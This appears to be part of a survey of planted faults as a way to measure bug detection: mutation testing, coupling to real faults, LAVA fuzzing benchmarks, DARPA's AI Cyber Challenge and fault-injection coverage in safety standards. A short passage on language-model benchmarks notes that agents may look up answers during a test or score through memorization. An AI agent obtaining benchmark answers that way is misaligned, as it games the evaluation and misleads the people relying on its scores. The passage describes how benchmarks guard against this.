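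The model often failed to plant a bug. A quarter of the 9,095 mutants were identical to the original code. Foster and colleagues inspected 381 others by hand and found that 137 were equivalent to the original. In 93 mutants, the model had only added a comment. One such comment described a bug caused by leaving out a check, but the check was still there. These comments also misled the model when it judged equivalence, and it recognised only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Discarding identical copies and removing the comments raised this to 96%. Anyone who uses a language model to plant flaws for a detection test needs a similar check, because flaws that were never planted will otherwise be counted as misses.

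Meta has since tried to catch bugs before they enter the code base. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes "hardening" tests, which pass now and guard against later mistakes, from "catching" tests, which should fail on a faulty change while it is still under review. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model infers what a code change is supposed to do and lists ways it could go wrong. The model turns each into a mutant of the old code and writes a test that kills the mutant. The system then runs the tests on the actual change. For 7.9% of changes, at least one test passed on the old code and failed on the new, compared with 1.6% to 3.6% for methods that ignored what had changed.

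Such a failure may mean only that the developer intended the new behaviour, so the team asked the engineers about 41 of them. Eight were bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. About one alarm in five was therefore correct, which is useful if dismissing a false alarm takes only a few minutes, as the engineers reported. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many bugs the tests missed.

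### What mutants reveal about tests written by language models

A language model can write tests with a higher mutation score if it is told which mutants its earlier tests missed. With this feedback, the system in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reached scores of 89.5% and 89.1% on two sets of small Java problems. But because the model wrote these tests to raise the score, the score is a less informative measure of how well they detect other faults.

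Models usually write tests for code that may already contain a bug. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, examined this with 145 past code changes to three Python libraries. They planted mutants in the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but that another test could catch. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed lines without seeing the correct version. Finally, they ran each test on both versions:

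| Type of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests enforced the fault 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they revealed it. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error. When Charoosaei and colleagues carried the faults forward through later versions of the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced them at the end.

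The percentages are uncertain because results within one code change tend to be similar. When Charoosaei and colleagues allowed for this, the interval for fault-enforcing tests in SciPy ran from 8.4% to 26.2%. They used only one model and had already removed every fault the developers' tests could catch, so the percentages do not apply to bugs in general. In ordinary use, the ratio of fault-enforcing to fault-revealing tests could be even higher, since test-writing tools usually discard any test that fails on the current code, including those that reveal a fault.

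A mutation score would not expose this problem, because mutation testing assumes the current program is correct. Suppose a developer ships the multiplication method with the bug in D, and a model writes a test requiring multiply(4, 3) to equal −12. When a mutation tool changes the minus back to a plus, it restores the correct program, but the test fails, so the tool records a kill and raises the score. Charoosaei and colleagues could identify such tests only because they had planted the faults themselves and still had the correct code.

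## Whether tests that catch mutants also catch real faults

To find out whether mutants can stand in for real faults, researchers collect bugs that developers found and fixed, put each one back into the program, and run the same tests on the faulty versions and on mutants. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) lists ten earlier studies of this kind, whose conclusions range from a strong relationship to a weak one. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Some examine whether suites with higher mutation scores catch more real faults, others whether the average score matches the average share of real faults caught, and others whether individual real faults are *coupled* to mutants, meaning that tests that kill the mutants also catch the fault.

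A study can find one of these without the others. Suppose that two programs each have 20 real faults and three test suites, with these invented results:

| Test suite | Mutation score | Real faults caught in program X | Real faults caught in program Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 7 (35%) | 18 (90%) |
| B | 80% | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
| C | 90% | 9 (45%) | 14 (70%) |

In program X, the score ranks the suites correctly, but the share of real faults that suite C catches is only half its score. This could happen if ten of the faults resembled mutants and were just as easy to catch, while the other ten were missing features that nobody had thought to test. In program Y, the average score and the average share of real faults caught are both 80%, but the suite with the highest score catches the fewest real faults of the three.

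### Average detection rates

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found the closest match between the detection rates for mutants and real faults. The study used Space, a C program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency, with 38 faults that developers had corrected during testing and use. The researchers drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each from a pool of 13,585 tests. On average, the suites caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

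Mutation scores matched real-fault detection less closely for individual suites. The scores ran from 65% to 82%, while detection rates for real faults ran from 53% to 97%. The score was therefore at least 15 percentage points too low for one suite and at least 12 too high for another.

Andrews and colleagues also tested seven small programs with faults that people had planted by hand. The average detection rate in these programs was 6 to 34 percentage points lower for the hand-planted faults than for mutants. The people who built this collection aimed for realistic faults but discarded any that 350 or more tests caught, about 38% of the total. On average, 3.5% of the available tests detected a given hand-planted fault, compared with 14% for a real fault in Space. Better tests for Space probably don't explain this difference, because mutants were harder to catch in Space than in most of the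 small programs. Filtering planted flaws by difficulty therefore partly determines the detection rate in advance.

Namin and Kakarla later used Space and its 38 faults with a different mutation tool. According to Just and colleagues, Namin and Kakarla found only a weak correlation between a suite's mutation score and its detection of real faults. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the averages can agree even when the score ranks individual suites badly, as in program Y.

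### Coupling of individual faults

Just and colleagues checked whether each of 357 real faults from five large Java programs was coupled to any mutant. For each fault, they ran the developers' tests without the one that exposed it, then put that test back. If that test also killed a mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled. They found that 262 of the faults, or 73%, were coupled.

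Coverage explains part of this result, because a test that reaches new code usually kills some mutants there whether or not it exposes a fault. Among the tests that exposed a fault without executing any new statements, 59% killed additional mutants, usually only one to three.

The design also measures coupling in only one direction. It shows that a test that catches the fault tends to kill a new mutant, but a developer who writes tests to kill mutants needs to know whether those tests will also catch the fault. Different tests may kill the same mutant, and some of them may miss the fault. Titcheu Chekam and colleagues found that only 2% of killable mutants led to tests that revealed the real fault, which suggests that this is common.

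Just and colleagues judged that better mutation operators could generate mutants coupled to 32 of the 95 uncoupled faults. In one of these, a programmer had searched text for the first full stop instead of the last. The researchers saw no suitable operator for the other 63. In 37 of those, developers had to modify or rewrite a faulty algorithm. Seven came from code that should not have been there. Others involved misused libraries or the limits of computer arithmetic. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. This fails when the product of two nonzero numbers is outside the range that the computer can represent and comes out as zero.

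Operators adapted to a particular project can produce mutants coupled to some of these faults. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2016), in *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better*, replaced names and values in the code with others used in the same project. The new and usual operators together produced mutants coupled to 80% of 253 real faults, but the new operators generated about four times as many mutants as the usual ones.

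Researchers have also examined whether real faults look like mutants. Gopinath and others (2014) counted how many tokens (the words and symbols of the code) each bug fix changed in more than 4,000 projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. Most faulty versions differed substantially from the corrected ones, which led them to question the competent programmer hypothesis, at least as typical mutation operators represent it. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, object that about 40% of the issues that projects label as bugs are really requests for improvements or other changes, and that many fixes include unrelated edits. They also think a program can be nearly correct and still need more than one small change.

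Stein and colleagues then took 397 real bugs from five Java projects and searched for chains of mutations that would turn the fixed code back into the faulty code. They concluded that the hypothesis seems to be true but that the usual mutation operators cannot reliably reproduce real bugs, mainly because these operators do not add new method calls or blocks of code.

But a fault that takes a large fix can still be coupled to a simple mutant. Suppose the programmer of the multiplication method in the previous section had forgotten the whole block that handles negative numbers. The fix would add four lines, but the faulty method would behave exactly like mutant C, which differs from the correct method by a single character. Both return 0 whenever *b* is negative, so any test that catches one catches the other. Conversely, changing `b < 0` to `b <= 0` in the same method looks like a typical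 slip but never changes the result. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes recent attempts to make planted faults more realistic by using machine learning to write ones that look like real faults. The multiplication example shows why the behavior of such faults also needs checking.

### The theoretical argument for coupling

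There is a simple reason to expect tests that catch small faults to catch combinations of them too. Suppose a program contains two small faults that act one after the other, and a test catches either one alone. The test misses the pair only if the second faulty step turns the wrong value it receives into the right answer. If the answer can take *r* values, all equally likely after an error, the probability of this is 1/*r*. For *k* independent tests, the probability that all of them miss the pair is

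$$P(\text{all miss}) = \left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^k$$

With 1,000 possible answers, a single test would miss the pair 0.1% of the time. With only yes or no as possible answers, a single test would miss it half the time, and three tests would all miss it 12.5% of the time.

The tests may not be independent, though. In the multiplication method, mistakes B and D cancel out for every negative *b*, so a hundred tests with negative values of *b* would all pass. The argument also assumes that the complex fault is made up of small changes that the tests would catch one at a time. Just and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had confirmed coupling between simple mutants and complex ones, which are built by combining simple mutants. But a real fault may be a missing feature, and mutating the existing code may not lead a tester to it.

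### Ranking test suites

Just and colleagues automatically generated 35,141 test suites to see whether mutation scores rank suites correctly. For each of 194 real faults, they compared suites that caught the fault with suites that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites executed. The suite that caught the fault had the higher score with an average probability of 0.66 to 0.81, depending on the program. This probability is equivalent to the AUROC, so 0.5 would be chance. In four of the five programs, the mutation score also correlated with fault detection more strongly than statement coverage did.

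These comparisons did not hold the number of tests fixed. A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more faults simply because it contains more tests. For example, EvoSuite, one of the test generators, produced suites averaging 171 tests when configured to kill mutants, and 24.1% of those suites caught the real fault. Its suites for covering branches averaged 21 tests, and 21.1% of them caught it.

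Papadakis and colleagues therefore compared suites of equal size, using real faults from four C and five Java programs. They report 420 faults in total, but their counts for the nine programs add up to 301. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection became weak, but the suites with the highest scores still caught significantly more faults than random suites of the same size.

Both results can hold if fault detection rises markedly only at high mutation scores, because a correlation calculated over the whole range then looks weak. Chekam and others (2017) found this pattern with 61 real faults in four C projects. Papadakis and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. The rest still count towards the score, so two suites' scores can differ by several points because of mutants that don't behave like any real fault.

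Chen and colleagues argue against holding suite size fixed. Whether to fix it depends on the decision being made. Researchers comparing two ways of choosing 100 tests need suites of equal size, but a developer deciding whether to write more tests doesn't, because adding tests is the usual way to raise the score.

Testing techniques can also rank differently on mutants than on real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) compared eight methods of ordering tests so that faults show up early. It used the same 357 real faults as Just and colleagues, and more than 35,000 mutants. In some programs, the method that did best on mutants was not the best on real faults. On average, the methods scored about 20% better on mutants than on real faults. After Luo and colleagues removed trivial and subsumed mutants, the methods scored about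 3% worse on mutants than on real faults.

### Mutants of neural networks

In a neural network, a fault may be in the training data or the training settings, and a test is an input with a known correct answer. A tester can make a mutant by changing the data or the training program and retraining the network, or by altering the trained network directly, for example by shuffling some of its weights (the numbers it learned in training). *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared both kinds of mutant with 86 real faults. The researchers trained each network five times, because results vary slightly between runs, and recorded which inputs the correct version classified correctly but the mutant or faulty version got wrong.

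The study used two measures. *Coupling strength* is the share of a mutant's failures that also occur with the real fault, the direction the Java study did not measure. *Overlap* is the number of shared failures divided by the number of inputs on which either version fails. If a mutant fails on 10 inputs, the real fault causes failures on 40, and 6 inputs are in both groups, the coupling strength is 6/10, or 60%, and the overlap is 6/44, or 14%. The study also weighted each input by how often it failed across the five runs.

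Mutants made by retraining were closer to the real faults. They had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64, counting ties in their favour. For most of the operators that require retraining, the median coupling strength was between 50% and about 60%, but the median overlap was only about 15% to 25%. Both measures were lower when the real fault was in the training data. Retraining also takes 60 to 150 times as much computation as altering a finished network, according to earlier studies cited by Ahmed and colleagues.

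Even a coupling strength of 60% may partly reflect how severe the real faults were. A network that gets nearly everything wrong will fail on nearly every input that a mutant fails on, so almost any mutant would appear strongly coupled to it. The opposite happened in one program with only 20 training examples, where the real fault cut accuracy to about 60% but every retrained mutant still passed every test.

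### Which uses of a mutation score the evidence supports

The evidence supports using mutants to improve a test suite, because suites with the highest mutation scores catch more real faults than other suites of the same size. It also supports using the scores to choose between two suites for the same program when one score is clearly higher, especially near the top of the range. A difference of a few points, or a rise from a low score to a middling one, is weak evidence of better fault detection. Researchers who compare testing techniques on mutants should repeat at least part of the comparison on real faults.

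The evidence does not support treating a mutation score as the detection rate for real faults. The averages matched in Space, but that is one program with 38 faults, and Just and colleagues explicitly do not interpret absolute scores. The mistake matters most when someone uses the score in Mills's formula to estimate how many faults remain. For suite C in program X, the formula would give one remaining fault, but there are 11.

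The real faults in these studies also do not represent all native flaws. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 bug fixes and kept only faults that they could isolate and that a developer's test reliably exposed. Ahmed and colleagues kept 86 of 221 faults, partly because many of the others could not run in their setup. Neither collection can include a fault that nobody has noticed, so the 73% coupling rate applies only to faults that someone eventually caught.

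## Planted bugs for comparing fuzzers

A *fuzzer* tests a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes and hangs. Many fuzzers start from a few valid files, change some of the bytes, and keep any changed file that makes the program run code that no earlier input reached. Crashes often come from memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for data, and attackers can often exploit them.

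A fuzzer's false alarms are easy to weed out, because each report comes with an input that anyone can use to rerun the program. Its misses are harder to count. Researchers usually ran several fuzzers on the same program and preferred the one that found the most bugs, but this doesn't show what share of the bugs it missed. One alternative is to use collections of past bugs. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) mentions a collection that took about six months to assemble and has only 14 bugs, and adds that developers may already have tuned their tools to find public bugs.

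### How LAVA plants a bug

LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition) plants memory errors in C programs automatically. It first runs the program on an ordinary input file and tracks which of the program's values depend on which bytes of the file. It then looks for bytes that have affected few or no branches and that the program still holds almost unaltered. Changing these bytes has little effect on the rest of the run.

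LAVA then looks for a later point in the same run where a wrong value could cause a memory error, such as an instruction to copy a block of data. It adds code that carries the unused bytes to that point and compares them with a chosen constant. If the bytes match, the program adds them to a memory address and reads or writes in the wrong place. Finally, LAVA compiles the program and checks that it crashes on a file containing the constant. In four programs, 10% to 53% of the candidates tested produced a working bug.

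Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried LAVA bugs on two well-known tools, which they did not name. One was a fuzzer. The other used *symbolic execution*, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead to a given point in the code. The researchers planted 69 bugs in `file`, a program that identifies file types, with one bug in each copy, and gave each tool five hours per copy. For 59 of the bugs, they varied how many of the 4.3 billion possible values of four bytes would set off the error:

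| Share of values that trigger the bug | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4.3 billion | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 1 in 34 million | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 in 262,144 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| 1 in 2,048 | 11 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 1 in 16 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The other ten bugs depended on two separate parts of the input. The fuzzer found two of them and the symbolic tool found one, for totals of 23 of 69 (33%) and 6 of 69 (9%). The fuzzer's total is not very informative on its own, since its detection rate ranged from 0% to 79% depending on a number that the experimenters chose.

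For a second collection, LAVA-M, they planted 2,265 bugs in four small Unix utilities, all of the hardest kind in the table. The fuzzer found 16 and the symbolic tool 27. Together, the tools found 41 different bugs, or 1.8%. This is probably the source of the claim in NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder* that many popular bug finders detect merely 2% of vulnerabilities. But the experiment covered only two tools, and 2,136 of the bugs were in a single program, `who`. In the other three programs, the tools found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18%.

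The formula for two inspectors also fails badly on LAVA-M. The tools found 16 and 27 bugs, with only two in common, so the formula estimates 16 × 27/2, or 216 bugs in total. That is less than a tenth of the true number, because neither tool could find most of the bugs.

### Tuning to LAVA-M

Every LAVA-M bug compares four bytes of the input with a constant in the program. A fuzzer can exploit this by collecting the constants into a *dictionary* and pasting them into its inputs, or by splitting each comparison into four one-byte comparisons. After the split, the program executes new code each time another byte is right, so the fuzzer needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses at the right position in the file instead of up to 4.3 billion. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had foreseen the splitting method and recommended using a variety of triggers in any full evaluation.

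Researchers adopted LAVA-M anyway, and scores rose steadily over the next year and a half. Then, in *Of Bugs and Baselines* (2018), Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, blogging as moyix, gave a dictionary to AFL, a standard fuzzer. Only one published tool, Angora, did better. He suspected that this "says more about deficiencies in our dataset than about the tools themselves". *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports that fairly simple techniques can find all of the LAVA-M bugs, and warns that they may not resemble real bugs. In the experiments of *SAVIOR* (2019), all the fuzzers reached the code containing the bugs immediately. Scores therefore depended mostly on whether a fuzzer could match a constant.

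*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* also criticized how researchers ran their experiments. Fuzzers make random choices, so a fuzzer may find a bug in one run and miss it in the next. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies* (2020), a set of slides on the work, describes a survey of 32 papers and an experiment that compared AFL with a newer fuzzer in 30 trials. Repeating the trials makes scores on LAVA-M more reliable, but doesn't make the bugs more realistic.

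*Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) also describes a plan to offer its method as a service that supplies fresh sets of unknown bugs on demand. Although fresh bugs stop developers from tuning a tool to particular constants, developers can still tune it to constants in general, so some evaluators hold back whole classes of flaw.

### Planted and native bugs in the same programs

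Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, compared planted bugs with native ones by running eight fuzzers on 20 targets for a total of 83.5 years of processor time. Sixteen of the targets came from Rode0day, a recurring competition with planted bugs, and the other four were LAVA-M. Three of the Rode0day programs also contained publicly reported native bugs, 50 in all. The table counts a bug as found if any fuzzer found it in any experiment:

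| Program | Planted bugs found | Reported native bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| file | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 |
| SQLite | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| tcpdump | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |
| Total | 155 of 204 (76%) | 0 of 50 |

If the native bugs were independent trials, the fuzzers' true detection rate for bugs like these would probably be below 6%. Triggering inputs existed for 35 of the 50 bugs, so most were certainly possible to find.

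Bundt and colleagues think the location of the bugs may explain much of this. LAVA can plant a bug only in code that its sample input executes, and fuzzers starting from similar inputs reach the same code quickly. In one program, LAVA had a single input and could plant bugs in only 2 of 12 source files. Native bugs tend to be further from the code that such inputs execute. Fuzzers found 827 of the 881 bugs in 15 Rode0day targets, but only 1 of 97 in another target, where the bugs were planted at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached. The comparison is imperfect because the method used to plant those 97 bugs does not check that any input can trigger them.

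Making the triggers more complicated helped less. Later versions of LAVA can require three input values to satisfy an equation such as *xy* − *z* = *C*, where *C* is a constant. A dictionary is of little use against such a trigger. These bugs were harder to find than the old ones, but still much easier to find than native bugs.

Selection also affects the comparison. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, point out that if developers used AFL before releasing a program, the bugs it caught are missing from any collection of native bugs based on released versions. A rate of 0 out of 50 is therefore too pessimistic for code that nobody has fuzzed, but auditors of mature software are also mostly looking for bugs that earlier testing missed.

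### Restored bugs and mutants

The Magma benchmark puts bugs that developers once fixed back into real programs. It uses no artificial triggers, and each bug is where a programmer actually made a mistake. Bundt and colleagues regard such hand-made collections as high in quality but still fairly small, and add that known bugs may favour improved versions of whichever technique found them first.

FixReverter gets around the shortage by looking for code that resembles a known kind of fix and undoing it. Security fixes often add a check, and deleting a similar check elsewhere may create a similar bug. Görz and colleagues describe a real fix in which programmers added a check that a size was at least 4 to an existing check that it was below 29. But deleting a check may have no effect, or may break the program completely. When the LAVA team tried a related approach, replacing a safer text-copying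 function with a riskier one throughout `bash`, the program crashed immediately.

Görz and colleagues object to modelling planted bugs on past fixes at all, because this favours tools that are good at finding past bugs. They doubt that anyone could have predicted Heartbleed, a famous 2014 flaw in encryption software, from earlier fixes. They instead made 141,278 mutants of seven programs, using 31 operators that introduce both ordinary slips and typical security mistakes. To save time, they put several mutations into the same program when no single input reached more than one of them, which cut the number of programs to fuzz to 37,146. Evaluating one fuzzer still took about four years of processor time.

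The best of the four fuzzers, AFL++, killed 8.8% of the mutants, and the worst killed 7.5%. About 97.5% of the kills came from inputs that the fuzzers had generated while exploring the original program, so almost none depended on a fuzzer detecting and targeting suspicious code. Adding a tool that turns hidden memory errors into crashes raised the best score only to 9.1%.

These scores are low partly because a fuzzer detects little except crashes. Görz and colleagues inspected 100 mutants that had survived a further 24 hours of fuzzing and judged that 11 were equivalent to the original, 5 could lead to a crash, and 84 changed the program's behaviour in ways unlikely to cause one. AFL++ reached 43,694 mutants and killed 12,378 of them, or 28%. If about 5% of the remaining 31,316 could cause a crash, AFL++ killed nearly 90% of the mutants that it reached and could have detected. The same run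 therefore gives a detection rate of 9%, 28% or nearly 90%, depending on which bugs a fuzzer should be expected to find.

Görz and colleagues also examined 100 recent security flaws and judged by hand that one of their mutations could recreate the flaw in 71 cases. This is close to the 73% that Just and colleagues found for Java faults, but the tests differ because Görz and colleagues did not measure whether the fuzzers would find the flaws.

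### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest recent test with planted bugs was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that combined fuzzers with language models to find and repair vulnerabilities in real C and Java software without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours. The figures below combine all teams' results. The final's figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and the semifinal's come from DARPA (2024) and the organisers' AIxCC slides.

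| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Native vulnerabilities found | 1 | 18 |

The 68% is a share of all 63 vulnerabilities, although DARPA in one place describes it as a share of those the teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the 54 they found.

The rise from 37% to 86% doesn't measure only progress, because the bugs were different. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reran the final's challenges with an ordinary fuzzer and no language model. (Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.) The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 bugs (30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java). The competing systems found 22 of the bugs it missed, but not the other 7. Fifteen of those 22 were in challenges about a recent change to the code, which indicated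 roughly where to look.

The organisers wrote most of the bugs by hand, drawing on past vulnerabilities but not copying them, so that language models could not have seen the answers in training. Some bugs were still artificial. Zhang and colleagues mention backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking contests, which a system could repair by deleting them. A few of the 63 were native bugs that the organisers had found while preparing the competition.

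Systems missed many bugs for reasons that had little to do with their ability to recognise them. One challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably brought down two of the leading systems. The winning system failed silently on every challenge built from one Java library. Another bug crashed the program only on its second run, so systems that checked each finding once discarded it. As with the faulty gate that Jeon described, a system could fail to report a bug because part of the test had not worked. The detection rate should include such failures when a user wants to know what the whole system will catch.

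The organisers also sent the teams 13 reports of possible vulnerabilities, 5 of them false, and asked which were real. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 right, compared with the 8 that a system would have got right by calling every report real.

Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 native vulnerabilities found in the final, of which the teams patched 12. Mills's formula would give a total of 25 × 63/54, or about 29, leaving only 4 undiscovered in some 54 million lines of code. That is hard to believe, so the native bugs were probably harder to find than the planted ones. The 86% detection rate also combines the results of seven systems, so someone who runs just one should expect to miss more.

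### Benchmarks for language models

Restored bugs have an extra weakness when the bug finder is a language model, which may have read about the bug and its fix during training. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that high scores on public benchmarks may reflect memorization. Artificial bugs can also mislead. *OpenAnt* cites earlier work in which detection accuracy averaged 10.5% higher on synthetic collections, such as Juliet, a large set of short test programs, than on real code.

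An agent that can run commands may also find the answer during the test. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can tell if known vulnerabilities are exploitable in a given program, therefore removes the version history and keeps the answers outside the agent's working environment. Agents can still search the web, but security experts wrote the answers for the benchmark and did not publish them.

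Results also depend on how much the agent knows at the start. In CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, the agent has to reproduce a vulnerability that somebody has already found. The coding agent Claude Code, running the model GLM-5.3, succeeds on 84.5% of these tasks, according to *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026). *VulnGym* (2026) sets the harder task of searching whole programs, using old versions that still contain 408 known vulnerabilities. It concludes that current coding agents remain limited at this task.

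## Fault injection and diagnostic coverage in safety standards

Safety-critical electronics, such as those in a brake controller or an emergency shutdown system, check themselves while they run. To meet a safety standard, the manufacturer has to show that these checks detect enough dangerous failures. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Engineers estimate the detection rate partly by *fault injection*, causing faults in a running or simulated system to see whether its safety mechanisms respond.

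### From a detection rate to a requirement

A failure is *dangerous* if it can stop the system from performing its safety function. *Diagnostic coverage* is the fraction of the dangerous failure rate that the built-in checks detect. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* gives the formula

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_D}$$

where λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures and λ_DD is the rate of those that the checks detect. Suppose a component has 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation. Coverage of 90% leaves 100 of them undetected, and coverage of 99% leaves 10.

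IEC 61508 distinguishes low, medium and high coverage, at 60%, 90% and 99%. It also sets four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with a maximum rate of dangerous failures. For a system in continuous use, the rate must be below 100 per billion hours at SIL 3 and below 10 at SIL 4. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that engineers add up the rates for every component in the safety function, and the total must stay within the limit. The component in the example would by itself use up the whole SIL 3 allowance with 90% coverage, but only a tenth of it with 99%.

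The same three percentages appear in a separate limit on the *safe failure fraction*, the share of all failures that are harmless or detected. A complex component with no backup, such as a single processor, needs at least 60% for SIL 1, 90% for SIL 2 and 99% for SIL 3. This fraction can be higher than the coverage. If the component in the example also has 1,000 harmless failures per billion hours, 90% coverage gives a safe failure fraction of 1,900/2,000, or 95%.

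ISO 26262 grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D (automotive safety integrity levels), where D is the most demanding, and sets numerical targets for the top three. The table combines the single-point targets that Infineon lists with the latent-fault targets in *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5* and the standard's limits on the remaining failure rate:

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Remaining failures per billion hours |
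|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 100 |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 100 |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10 |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that cannot cause a hazard on their own, either because they are harmless or because a safety mechanism handles them. The latent-fault metric covers faults that do no harm until another fault occurs. A broken check is a typical example, since nobody notices it until the check is needed. Jeon's release gate had this kind of problem, because it passed every build after its own checks had stopped working.

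The current editions of ISO 26262, from 2018, and IEC 61508, from 2010, are both the second. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition of IEC 61508. Voting on its hardware part, which adds requirements for diagnostic functions, is due to close on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*.

### The steps of a campaign

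Engineers estimate some coverage figures instead of measuring them. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* describes a process that starts with a cautious estimate for each part of a chip and refines it by fault analysis only where necessary.

A fault-injection campaign begins with a *fault model*, a simplified description of what can go wrong. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the two most common models. A *stuck-at* fault holds a bit permanently at 0 or 1, like a broken connection. A *bit flip* reverses a bit once, as a particle of radiation can.

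The engineers then choose where and when each fault occurs. *Whose Fault Is It* recommends picking a signal in the circuit and a clock cycle at random for each fault. Many such faults have no effect, for example because the program overwrites the faulty value before using it. According to *Reducing the Cost of Fault Injection* (2005), often 80% to 90% of randomly injected faults cannot disturb the system.

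Engineers can inject faults into software, a detailed simulation of the circuit, a programmable prototype chip or the finished product. Software injection is cheap and possible before the chip exists, but it is less accurate. Exposing the real chip to radiation is the most realistic method, but it requires a special facility and is hard to repeat. Results may not carry over between methods. According to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), fault rates from programmable prototypes do not directly translate to finished chips. In *Statistical Fault Injection*, Ramachandran, Kudva and colleagues (2008) validated bit flips in an emulated IBM POWER6 processor against particle-beam tests.

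After each injection, engineers compare the output with that of a fault-free run. The fault may have had no effect, the hardware may have corrected or reported it, the system may have hung, or the output may be wrong without any warning, which is called *silent data corruption*.

The estimate depends on which of these outcomes go into the denominator. Suppose 10,000 faults are injected, of which 8,500 have no effect, 1,350 are detected by the checks and 150 cause silent errors. If all the detected faults would otherwise have been dangerous, the diagnostic coverage is 1,350/1,500, or 90%. The single-point fault metric also counts harmless faults, so if all the faults are equally common it is 9,850/10,000, or 98.5%. Both figures may be too high, because a fault that has no effect in one program may cause an error in another that makes more use of the same circuit.

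### How many faults to inject

A large chip has far too many possible faults to try them all. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection: Quantified Error and Confidence*, showed how to calculate the number of random injections needed for a chosen margin of error. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, give the formula as

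$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2 \, \dfrac{N-1}{t^2 \, p(1-p)}}$$

Here *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* is the margin of error, *p* is the expected share of faults with the outcome of interest, and *t* depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). The formula comes from the usual margin of error for a proportion, *e* = *t*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with a correction for drawing from a finite set. When *N* is very large, it reduces to

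$$n = \frac{t^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.01^2} = 9{,}604$$

Engineers don't know *p* beforehand, so they usually take 0.5, which gives the largest sample. The number of possible faults has little effect on the sample size unless that number is small. For example, 17 million possible faults require 9,599 injections, and 27,648 require about 7,130.

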